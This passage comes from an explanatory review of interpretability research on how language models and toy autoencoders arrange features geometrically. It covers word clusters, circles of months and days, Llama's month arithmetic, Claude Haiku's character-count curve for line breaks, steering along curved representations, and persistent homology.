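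Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of toy model on the words of Wikipedia articles. Related words lay close together when dimensions were scarce and moved apart when there were more. There was a hint of this in the earlier toy models, where pairs of features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions when there was room and otherwise lay side by side. Real text has much richer correlations, and in this setting a researcher can vary the model's capacity while keeping the text the same.

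### Rebuilding a list of words

Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out prepositions and other very common words. They turned each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 entries, where an entry is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in the block and 0 if it doesn't. This list is called a *bag of words* because it ignores word order. The process gave 1.6 million samples for training and 180,000 for validation. Each feature is the presence of a word, so the features are known in advance, whereas researchers have to guess the features of a language model.

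As in the earlier toy models, the model compresses the list *f* into *m* numbers, h = Wf, and rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In this section *m* is the number of dimensions and *d* the number of features, as in the paper, which reverses the letters in Garg and colleagues' bounds. If wᵢ is the direction of word *i*, its rebuilt value is

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ ).

The term with fᵢ is the signal, and the sum over the other words is the interference. When features are sparse and independent, interference is noise, and the model does best when it keeps that noise small or negative so that the ReLU can remove it. But interference can help if the other words in the block are evidence that word *i* is also there.

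Suppose "Los" and "Angeles" always occur together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. When both are present, *h* is 1.41, and each word's reading is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. Each word contributes half of each reading. The arrangement fails if "Los" occurs alone, because both words then get a reading of 0.5.

The same thing can happen in larger groups. If the prominence of the 12 months in a text always follows a smooth wave, highest at one time of year and lowest six months away, then all samples lie in a plane when measured from their averages. Two dimensions are therefore enough to rebuild them exactly without a ReLU. The best solution puts the months on a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. A month's own signal supplies only a sixth of its rebuilt value, and the other 11 months supply the rest. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.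 Whenever the data fit into *m* dimensions, the best linear autoencoder makes no error, so the interference for word *i* must equal (1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ, which is proportional to the signal.

This kind of sharing works only when features are correlated. Shi and colleagues show that if *d* features are uncorrelated and equally variable, even the best linear readout from *m* dimensions leaves (*d* − *m*)/*d* of their variance unexplained. With 10,000 such features and 200 dimensions, it would recover only 2% of the variance. Real text lies between the two extremes, with a few strong patterns that many words share and many weaker ones.

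### Why weight decay favours sharing

*Weight decay* keeps weights small during training, roughly by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. For this autoencoder, that sum is the total squared length of the word vectors. If the model relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each word's signal has to come through at nearly full strength by itself. Each squared length is then about 1, so the total is about *d*, the number of words represented.

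A model that uses constructive interference needs much less. In the linear case, the best WᵀW is a *projector* onto the *m* leading principal components of the data, meaning that it keeps the part of the data along those components and removes everything else. A projector of this kind has *m* eigenvalues equal to 1, and all its others are 0. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared lengths of the word vectors, and the diagonal entries of any matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, so

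Σᵢ |wᵢ|² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = m.

With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the model compresses a list of 10,000 numbers into 200. It uses the same table to compress the list and to rebuild it. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) notes that sharing the table doesn't worsen the best solution for a linear autoencoder with one dimension, because that solution is symmetric anyway.

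The smaller weights are only an advantage if a few components carry most of the variance, since the projector loses everything outside them. For a linear autoencoder, we can calculate how the penalty affects each component. Let *s* be the variance of a component, *p* the matching eigenvalue of WᵀW and λ the strength of the penalty. The component adds s(1 − p)² + λp to the loss, which is smallest when

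p = 1 − λ/(2s),

or when p = 0 if *s* is below λ/2. Weight decay therefore removes the weakest components entirely and has little effect on the strongest, which are the patterns that many words share. This is similar to reducing the number of dimensions.

This is compatible with the scaling experiments of Liu and colleagues, even though strong weight decay left their model with only the most frequent features. Their features were independent, so related features couldn't help rebuild one with a short vector, and the model could reduce its weights only by dropping features. They also counted a feature as represented only if its vector was longer than 0.5. Each vector in the ideal circle of months has a length of 0.41, so by their count the model would represent none of the months, even though it rebuilds all of them perfectly.

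### From circles to separate directions

Prieto and colleagues first used artificial data with 12 features arranged in a cycle, like the months of the year. At their default settings, a sample centred on January includes January with a probability of about 95%, February with 91%, April with 12% and July with 0.1%. The data had the same cyclic correlations throughout, but the ReLU model learned the same circular arrangement as a linear one only when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it put features in opposite pairs. Six dimensions are exactly enough for six pairs, and months far apart in the cycle seldom occur together, so pairing them would rarely make them cancel. With 12 dimensions, every month had its own perpendicular direction.

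On Wikipedia text, a model with 200 dimensions grouped words into clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned at 800 dimensions when the researchers added weight decay. Science words formed a large cluster at 200 dimensions, with smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology inside it. The strength of the clusters is judged by eye from two-dimensional plots made with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Two other plotting methods also showed the clusters.

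Swapping the vectors of two features makes no difference in a toy model with independent, equally important features, but here it would usually make reconstruction worse. If "December" swapped vectors with an unrelated word, it could no longer help reconstruct "Christmas". This supports one possible argument for the strong resource description, that placing related words together itself saves room. But the saving depends on which words people use together, so the arrangement is also semantic in the distributional sense.

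Besides varying the model's capacity, Prieto and colleagues changed the statistics of the text by using longer blocks. Although longer blocks contain more words, fewer principal components explained 95% of their variance, because topic patterns were clearer. A linear readout could then reproduce more of the ReLU model's output, so the model was relying more on shared structure in the text.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

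Prieto and colleagues distinguish two forms of superposition to find out which words depend on the ReLU. A feature is in *linear superposition* if its direction overlaps with others and a linear decoder can still recover it to a chosen accuracy. It is in *non-linear superposition* if some decoder can recover it that accurately but no linear one can. They measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. The two independent features that point in opposite directions in the toy models are in non-linear superposition at any R² threshold above 0.5.

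The months are in linear superposition. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, their vectors formed a circle in calendar order on the two leading principal components, and no two were perpendicular. A linear decoder recovered which months a block of text mentioned with an R² of 0.98. The vectors must also differ along dimensions beyond these two, because a block may mention March and October but no other month, and a linear decoder could not recover 12 separate yes-or-no facts this accurately from two dimensions.

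The circle is therefore compatible with the idea that each feature has its own direction. The features are "January is present", "February is present" and so on, and their 12 directions happen to be arranged in a ring. The case is different if the feature is the time of year itself, as a continuous quantity that the model reads from an angle. (Networks trained on modular addition also form circles, although their training data contain no correlations between numbers.)

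With a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent of the 10,000 words were in linear superposition in an 800-dimensional model, and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 met neither definition, presumably because the model rebuilt them too poorly. Shi and colleagues measure how densely a model packs its features by the number it can recover per dimension. This model recovers at least 5.7 words per dimension, but only 0.65 with a linear decoder. So the linear group alone doesn't show that the model fits more words than it has dimensions, and most of the packing depends on the ReLU.

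The two groups don't divide words into those that interference helps and those that it harms, because a word can need both correlated neighbours and a ReLU. For example, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had a validation R² above 0.5, but the model hardly reconstructed any of these words when it was the only one in the input. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

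The Los Angeles example can work in the same way. If both words have a weight of 1 and a bias of −1, each gets a reading of 2 − 1 = 1 when they occur together. When only one occurs, both get a reading of 1 − 1 = 0. The absent word no longer gets a false reading, but the word that did occur is missed. "Christmas" is frequent enough to get a reading of 0.2 even when it occurs alone, and "December" raises the reading further. The 12 months together add almost nothing because their contributions nearly cancel, which makes sense because a text that mentions every month is not especially likely to be about Christmas.

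(The validation scores may be somewhat generous. The number of samples suggests that a new block starts at every line, so neighbouring blocks share most of their words. If the researchers chose the validation blocks at random, most of their text also occurs in the training set.)

Meaningful clusters also remained when Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words with an R² below 0.3. The model seems to position a rare word according to the words it appears with before it has enough room to represent the word itself. A medical term's position near other medical terms therefore doesn't show that the model can tell them apart. These clusters are difficult to explain if the geometry reflects only the model's success at separating words.

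This kind of geometry disappears at different model sizes for different groups of words. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals by measuring the total overlap within each group as the number of dimensions grew. In small models, both groups were arranged in order. The months became nearly perpendicular to one another first, at a size where the Roman numerals were still in order. This is probably because articles mention months more often, so the model gains more by giving each month its own direction. If language models behave similarly, a wider model could lose the geometric relations between common concepts while keeping those between rarer ones.

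### Why more room has opposite effects

The disappearance of the circle is surprising because the months still form a circle in Karkada and colleagues' main theory of word embeddings, where the model has as many dimensions as there are words. The following explanation is an inference from the two papers' loss functions, which neither paper compares in this way.

Both models adjust the Gram matrix of the word vectors, G = WᵀW. The linear version of the autoencoder minimises the average of

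|f − Gf|²,

while the word embedding minimises

|M* − G|²,

where M* is the normalized table of co-occurrences and the squared bars mean the sum of all squared entries. With unlimited room, the autoencoder does best if *G* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All words are then perpendicular. The embedding does best if G = M*, provided that M* has no negative eigenvalues, and this keeps every relation in the table.

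With limited room, both models keep the leading eigenvectors of a table of statistics. For the autoencoder, this is the covariance matrix of the words. It gives each eigenvector it keeps a weight of 1, whereas the embedding gives each one a weight equal to its eigenvalue. To isolate the effect of the objective, suppose both tables have the numbers from the four-season example, 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones. The dot products in *G* are then:

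| Dimensions | Objective | Winter with itself | Winter and spring | Winter and summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Embedding | 0.925 | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| 4 | Autoencoder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Embedding | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In three dimensions, both the autoencoder and the embedding place winter closer to spring than to summer. With a fourth dimension, the autoencoder loses this relation and the embedding reproduces it exactly. The autoencoder is trained to recover each word, so relations between words are useful to it only when it has too few dimensions to store the words separately. The embedding is trained to reproduce the relations themselves, so extra dimensions let it reproduce them more accurately.

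This makes it harder to interpret what happens to a pattern when a model is widened. If the circular arrangement of the months weakened in a wider language model, limited capacity would be part of the explanation. If the circle persisted, that would not show that the model represents the calendar in some deeper sense, because the training objective may reward the model just for reproducing word co-occurrences.

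The comparison also depends on the autoencoder using one table for both steps. With a separate table *V* for rebuilding, perfect recovery requires only VᵀW = I. Any invertible *W* then works with a suitable *V*, so related words could remain close in *W* no matter how much room there is. A language model's outputs leave angles undetermined for the same reason. A penalty on the weights of both tables would remove much of this freedom, because their total squared length is smallest when all the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Prieto and colleagues leave autoencoders with separate tables to future work.

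### How far the result carries over to language models

Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, where the days of the week again formed a circle. They also trained a small transformer, with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 16,000 words, on WikiText-103. At each position, it had to output all the words that had appeared so far. Semantic clusters and a circle of months also emerged in this model, so the effect doesn't require bag-of-words input or a model with a single compression step. But the transformer still had to recover its input, and it also used the same table for input and output.

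Liu and colleagues point out that their toy model's task differs from predicting the next word. The toy model's inputs and outputs share one space, whereas a language model maps a document to a token in a different space. They consider the toy model adequate for studying how loss depends on width. For that purpose, it may be enough that features are sparse and differ in importance. But where individual words end up depends on more specific properties of the data and the objective.

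The simplest language model, which has no layers, resembles the word embedding in this respect, because more dimensions let it reproduce more accurately how often each token follows any other. Some tasks also push larger models to behave like the autoencoder. To repeat a name from earlier in a document, for example, a model has to preserve exactly which name it was, not just which names it resembles. The two pressures could vary in strength from layer to layer.

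A bag of words also favours relations of topic. Two words are related if they appear in the same 20 lines, so "doctor" and "hospital" would be close. For a model that predicts the next word, it also helps to represent "doctor" and "lawyer" similarly, since both can follow "She works as a". Like the word embeddings, the autoencoder has only one vector for both senses of "May".

The autoencoder evidence therefore makes it plausible that limited room contributes to the clusters and circles in language models, but does not show how much. One could estimate this by training next-word predictors of several widths on the same text and measuring the overlaps within groups of common and rare words. If capacity matters as it does in the autoencoder, the overlaps should fade as the models become wider, starting with the common words.

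## Curved structures and whether the model uses them

In the circle of months from Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, each point was a separate feature. A model could also represent one quantity that varies continuously, such as the number of characters so far on a line. Its representations would then move along a curve as the quantity changes. Such a curve or surface is called a *representation manifold*.

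A claim about such a curve can mean that the shape is visible when researchers plot the vectors, that a probe can read the quantity from them, or that the model computes with the curve. Only the last gives the curve a function in the model, and testing it requires an intervention. In such tests, Llama doesn't seem to use its circle of months to add months, but Claude does seem to use a curve of character counts to decide where to end a line.

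### Days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be two separate features if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Dog breeds can also be split if a token names only one breed, because each breed can then have its own direction. The points of a unit circle can't be split in either way. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one has to be 0, and the coordinates still depend on each other however the axes are rotated.

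Real vectors rarely fit such a definition exactly, so the paper scores how close they come. One score is the amount of information the two coordinates share, at the rotation that minimizes it. The other is the largest fraction of points that fit into a thin band. When the seven days sit at the corners of a heptagon, a line through two corners contains two sevenths of them, so on the second score they look more reducible than a continuous ring would.

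Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find circles. Training penalises active directions, so an autoencoder learns many directions around a circle, each active for a short arc, rather than two that would both be active at almost every point. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so the researchers grouped directions by cosine similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores. They found few other shapes that they could interpret.

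They then tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 got 8 of 49 questions about days right and 10 of 144 about months, which is about as good as guessing. Its circles are plainly visible, but they don't improve its answers here. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the representation of the starting day to another day's place on the circle. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, in case the day was also encoded there. In early layers, this changed the answer scores almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended on the point's angle.

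Later layers therefore read the day from this plane. But the experiment doesn't show that they depend on the days being in order. If the seven points were in a random order, one could still move a vector from Monday's point to Thursday's, and a model that had learned which point belongs to which day would respond the same way. To find out whether the order matters, we have to trace the model's calculation.

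### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14, then converting 14 to February. A model could instead turn August's point through half a circle, and small networks trained only on modular addition do calculate with circles.

They searched each layer for a small subspace that carries one variable, such as the starting month. If the subspace is the right one, copying its contents from a prompt about October into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. At the last token of the prompt, just before the feedforward part of layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time, both for the starting month and for the number of months to add. Just after the feedforward part, success for the starting month fell by about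 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer now worked. The model had evidently combined its two inputs in that feedforward part. Yet a circle of months did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Before that, the circle appeared only at the token that names the starting month.

On a circle of 12 months, 9 and 21 are the same point, since both mean September. To test whether the model distinguishes them, Feucht and colleagues copied the result of a months question into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of cases the model wrote the number that base-10 addition predicts, so it gave different answers for 9 and 21. (This figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14, which were oddly common.) It never wrote a month. The copied result gave the right sum even for many questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where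 the sum is 30. Copying also worked in the other direction. When the researchers inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a months question, Llama answered "February". Such transfers succeeded about as often as Llama normally answers months questions correctly.

The model represents the sum on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which reflect the decimal system. On the circle with period 10, 9 lies at 324 degrees and 21 at 36 degrees. The numbers 14 and 24 share a position on that circle but have different positions on the circle with period 20.

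Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, do most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums. In one neuron, the first sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. Their product is large only if both conditions hold, and the total then also leaves a remainder of 1. The neuron then adds a vector in the plane of the circle with period 5, and the vectors from all the neurons for that circle combine to point at the correct angle.

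These results can be reconciled with those of Engels and colleagues. Later layers can use the circle at the month's token to identify the month in the prompt, even if the model doesn't find the answer by moving around the circle. August's position on the circle then has functional meaning, but the order of the calendar plays no demonstrated part in the sum. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forward, and they don't know how the model turns 14 into February. They also had to amplify the number circles tenfold to steer the answers, so later layers probably use other information too.

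### Between Monday and Tuesday

One can draw a smooth curve through any seven points, so a ring of weekdays doesn't by itself show that the model represents anything between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved Monday's representation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday, as if the ring represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the days behave more like seven discrete states.

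They fitted a closed curve through the average vectors of the seven days and moved representations around it at constant speed. In layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. In layer 28 of 32, the change was smoother. This difference between layers may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues, earlier in 2026, found smooth changes when they steered around the ring in a late layer, where fewer layers remain to turn a gradual movement into steps.

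Clock times affected the representations, but almost entirely in directions outside the plane of the days. The main direction for the hour was at 88 degrees to that plane. Within the plane, a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far. When the researchers steered the day halfway to its neighbour in prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length off the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

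In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty about the day mostly moved the vector toward the centre of the ring, along the line for one of the two days, so uncertainty doesn't fill the gaps between days on the ring either.

In ordinary web text, representations of the same day of the week were widely scattered, and some fell between days on the plot. Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each passage that differed only in the final day. The context shifted all seven days together while largely keeping their arrangement and orientation. After they subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clusters. So a vector that seems to lie between Monday and Tuesday may be an ordinary representation of Monday in an unusual context.

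The steering result for clock times is the most convincing part, because it compares two directions by their effect on the quantity in question. The dial-like response is harder to interpret. The scores of the weekday names partly explain it, and researchers don't yet know why such stable regions form. The days of the week are also seven separate words, so it isn't very surprising that they have seven separate states. A quantity with many values is a better test of whether a model can use a curve.

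### Counting characters in Claude

When a text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will end. It receives tokens rather than characters, and the input doesn't include the tokens' lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. They replaced the line breaks in prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks well at every width.

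The model first estimates how many characters the current line contains. Each token's embedding carries information about the token's length, and several attention heads combine these lengths. Each head computes a weighted sum over earlier tokens. One head attends only to the last line break for about four tokens after it, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. In effect, it multiplies a number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Other heads do the same over different ranges. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs lies on a curve.

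The researchers averaged the representations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so the curve could not have been inferred from the probe's success.

Haiku also has a curve for the width of earlier lines, and its attention heads compare the two. To see why a curve helps, suppose both curves are circles on which each character corresponds to 2 degrees. A width of 50 is then at 100 degrees and a count of 45 is at 90. If a head rotates the counts by 10 degrees before taking dot products, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. The same rotation lines up a count of 95 with a width of 100, so the head can detect the last few characters of a line of any width. If the counts lay on a straight line instead, the dot product would grow with the count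 rather than peak near the end of the line.

This match is still too broad, because a count of 49 has a cosine of 0.99 with a width of 50 after the turn. On a second circle with 10 degrees per character, the cosine would be 0.77. That circle repeats every 36 characters, so the model needs the slower circle too. The actual curve combines slow and fast variation, and in Haiku the heads turn one counting curve to line up with the other at a small offset. A single head's output doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining.

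Finally, the model has to determine whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the line has used 42 of its 50 characters, so 8 remain, but the expected next word, " aluminum.", needs 10. Haiku represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single weighted sum can subtract the space from the length. The line should break when the result is positive, as it is here (10 − 8 = 2). The researchers derived such a linear boundary from average vectors and applied it to real text. Given one position where a line ends and one where it doesn't, it scored the line-ending position higher 91% of the time.

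The interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace for the count increased the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Within this subspace, replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the one for another count was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The researchers also looked for inputs that would disrupt the heads, and noticed that some of them attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew the attention of these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had been 79% likely. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only moderate effects, and most of the strongly disruptive ones were related to code.

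This is much stronger evidence of use than there is for the circle of months, because the account identifies which operation acts on the curve and even helped predict what would disrupt the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues analyzed the curves only in Haiku. For two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, they published diagrams of which features contribute to a line break on one prompt, but no comparable study of the geometry.

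### Why the curve has ripples

The count curve has to keep 150 values apart in about six dimensions. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Placing them on a straight line would take only one, but either the vectors for high counts would be very long or neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish. A curve that bends through several dimensions can be longer without longer vectors, which leaves more room between neighbouring counts.

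To see how this produces ripples, suppose the counts formed a closed ring and each should be similar only to its nearest neighbours. Their ideal Gram matrix would have a narrow band of high values along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As with the months, the best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps the largest waves. With five dimensions, these are a constant and the sines and cosines that complete one and two cycles. For a very narrow band they have almost equal weight, so the cosine between two counts at angle θ on the ring is about

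(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

The inner product of two counts' vectors is 1 when the counts are 0 degrees apart on the circle and 0 when they are 72 degrees apart. It falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. The ideal matrix had zeros at these larger distances, so the rebound is a form of interference, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. If 150 counts were evenly spaced on a plain circle of radius 1, neighboring counts would be 0.042 apart. In five dimensions they are 0.059 apart, although all the vectors still have length 1. Adding faster waves increases the distance further.

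Haiku shows the predicted pattern of positive and negative cosines. The same mathematics produces the ripples in word embeddings, but there the band in the table comes from how often words occur together. Haiku also uses fewer dimensions when it has fewer values to represent. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance for the number of characters remaining, where the researchers considered only values below 40. This fits the resource description well, though comparing two quantities in one model is a less direct test than training models of different widths.

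The need to keep counts apart doesn't fully explain the curve, however. If Haiku scattered the 150 counts at random over a sphere in six dimensions, most neighbouring counts would be much farther apart than they are on the curve. The model's estimate of the count is imprecise (the researchers' probes are typically off by about 5 characters), so it helps if neighbouring counts have similar vectors. The heads also need a linear operation that moves every count along the curve by the same amount. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most strongly curved arrangements don't allow this, but one built from complete waves does. So the curve ripples because the number of dimensions is limited, and the calculation restricts which rippled shapes it can take.

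### One curve or ten features

Gurnee and colleagues first found the character count with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its features covered the range of counts. For example, one was active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and their weighted sums reproduced the curve quite closely, apart from slight kinks near each feature's direction.

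In Haiku, sparse autoencoder dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges, although some features split according to the width of the line. This eases one worry about using sparse autoencoders on manifolds, which is that a larger dictionary might cut the curve into ever smaller pieces. Together the features capture the curve, but each covers only part of it, so someone who examined them one at a time would find several detectors for line positions and could easily miss the curve. Engels and colleagues similarly had to group directions before their circles appeared.

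The features were still useful for working out which quantities to look for. The researchers had begun with probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. The curve then made the calculation much simpler to describe, but they could draw the curve only because they knew what to order the vectors by. A concept without an obvious scale would be much harder to reassemble from its features.

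### A map without correlated inputs

Shapes can also arise when inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues explain these shapes by distinguishing *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which record a number such as a coordinate. A network that needs a coordinate for a calculation may learn it even if no two inputs tend to occur together.

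They tested this with the 1,000 most populous US cities. A small network received two cities and had to output the direction from one to the other, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so the network could not learn which cities were close from how often they were paired. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, and plotting these predictions produced a map.

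Prieto and colleagues also removed parts of the representations to see what the network used. They did the same for a network trained on modular addition, where the values are sines and cosines:

| What remains of the representation | Accuracy on the map | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.16% | 93.99% |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.43% | 3.11% |

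With four possible directions, 22% is about chance. Both networks therefore depend on the coordinates in these few dimensions. A network would still need the coordinates if it had room to give every city its own direction, so crowding doesn't explain the shape.

The map still comes from the training data. The inputs are uncorrelated, but the network can learn the map from the correct answers, which depend on where the cities are. The distinction between inputs and answers is less clear in a language model, because text supplies both. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the pattern in which features occur together. That check can't show whether a language model's circle of months exists to support arithmetic, but the base-10 mechanism in Llama suggests that it doesn't. The character count looks more like value-coding, because a token has only one position in its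 line and predicting the line break requires that number.

### Steering along a curve

If the values of a quantity lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through points that no value occupies. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when they steered a model through such points. They gave Llama 3.2 a series of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. Its representations formed one curve as the mean varied and another as the standard deviation varied. Unlike the arcs between the days, these curves pass through intermediate values that the researchers had given the model.

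They then took representations for a mean of 300 and tried to shift the output's mean to 500. One method added half the difference between the average vectors for 700 and 300. By the time the output's mean reached 500, its spread was far too wide. Following the curve instead kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

A model can therefore predict the right mean with the wrong spread. If it assigned equal probability to true means of 300 and 700, its average prediction would also be 500, but its standard deviation would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Llama's predictions spread out like this without intervention when the numbers suddenly switch from a mean of 300 to one of 700. Their mean adjusts quickly, but their spread takes about 300 tokens to return to normal. Changing the representation in a straight line can thus turn a confident prediction of one value into something more like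 uncertainty.

Linear probes still identified the mean with 87% accuracy in the earliest layer and 99% in the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked less well the higher the pair of means, and steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 also distorted the output. Steering along a curve fitted to the probes kept the standard deviation nearly constant, though only for means between about 300 and 500. Park and colleagues had already shown that reading and steering can require different directions, and on a curve the steering direction also changes from one point to the next.

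One curve for the mean and one for the standard deviation don't determine the whole surface. When Sarfati and colleagues added a shift along one curve to a shift along the other, the result missed the true representations for distributions in which both the mean and the standard deviation had changed. The experiments with average vectors intervened in the last layer, where Gupta and colleagues found that movements along a curve translate most directly into the output. These experiments show how the output depends on the curve, but finding out whether Llama uses the curve to work out the distribution would take interventions in earlier layers.

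## Topology and the distinctions a model keeps

Topologically, Haiku's curve of character counts is a line segment. The ripples that separate neighbouring counts are geometric, because straightening them would not change the topology. Some researchers look for holes, which are topological in the strict sense, but their methods depend on distances. Others use "topology" loosely to mean which inputs a model distinguishes. In exact arithmetic, a transformer almost certainly gives each input a different representation, even before training. Limited dimensions and precision therefore affect the distances between these representations, which topology ignores.

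### Finding holes in a cloud of points

A finite set of points has no holes, so *persistent homology* first connects the points. In the usual version, one draws a line between any two points whose distance is at most ε and fills in a triangle once it has all three sides. One then increases ε from zero and records when separate pieces merge and when loops appear and disappear.

The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are separate pieces while ε is below 1. When ε reaches 1, all four sides appear, joining the corners into one piece that encloses a loop. When ε reaches √2, about 1.41, the diagonals appear and the triangles fill in, so the loop disappears. A *barcode* records these changes with one bar for each piece or loop. Here it has three bars from 0 to 1 for the pieces that merge, one bar that starts at 0 and never ends for the piece that remains, and one bar from 1 to 1.41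 for the loop.

A long bar suggests a real hole, while a short one may be an accident of where the points lie. If the 12 months were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their loop would appear at 0.52 and last until 1.73.

If we stretch the square into a rectangle with sides of 1 and 3, the loop lasts only from 3 to 3.16. The rectangle's outline has the same topology as the square's, but its bar is less than half as long, so someone looking for long bars might dismiss it. *TIPS* (2026), which computes barcodes for the tokens of a question, acknowledges that the distances between points determine the bars for both pieces and loops. Stretching a model's output vectors would also change their barcode, even though it need not change the model's predictions.

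### Holes in language models

Fitz and colleagues applied persistent homology to one sentence at a time, using the vectors of its tokens in a given layer as the cloud of points. They summarised the result in a number they call *perforation*:

φ = H₁ log 2 + H₂ log 3 + H₃ log 5 + …

H₁ is the number of loops, H₂ the number of enclosed cavities, and so on for higher dimensions. The surface of a doughnut has two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube, and one cavity, so its perforation φ is 2 log 2 + log 3, or about 2.5. Because the weights are logarithms of prime numbers, we can recover the counts from φ. For the doughnut, *e* to the power of φ is 12, whose only prime factorisation is 2 × 2 × 3.

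They first trained LSTMs, an older kind of language model that reads one token at a time and updates a running state. In English, German and Japanese, the perforation of the hidden states rose from near zero to the mid-teens during training, which would mean about 20 holes per sentence if all the holes were loops. The perforation of the input embeddings fell from the mid-teens to near zero within 20 passes through the data. When the training text was randomly drawn words, the perforation of the hidden states stayed near zero.

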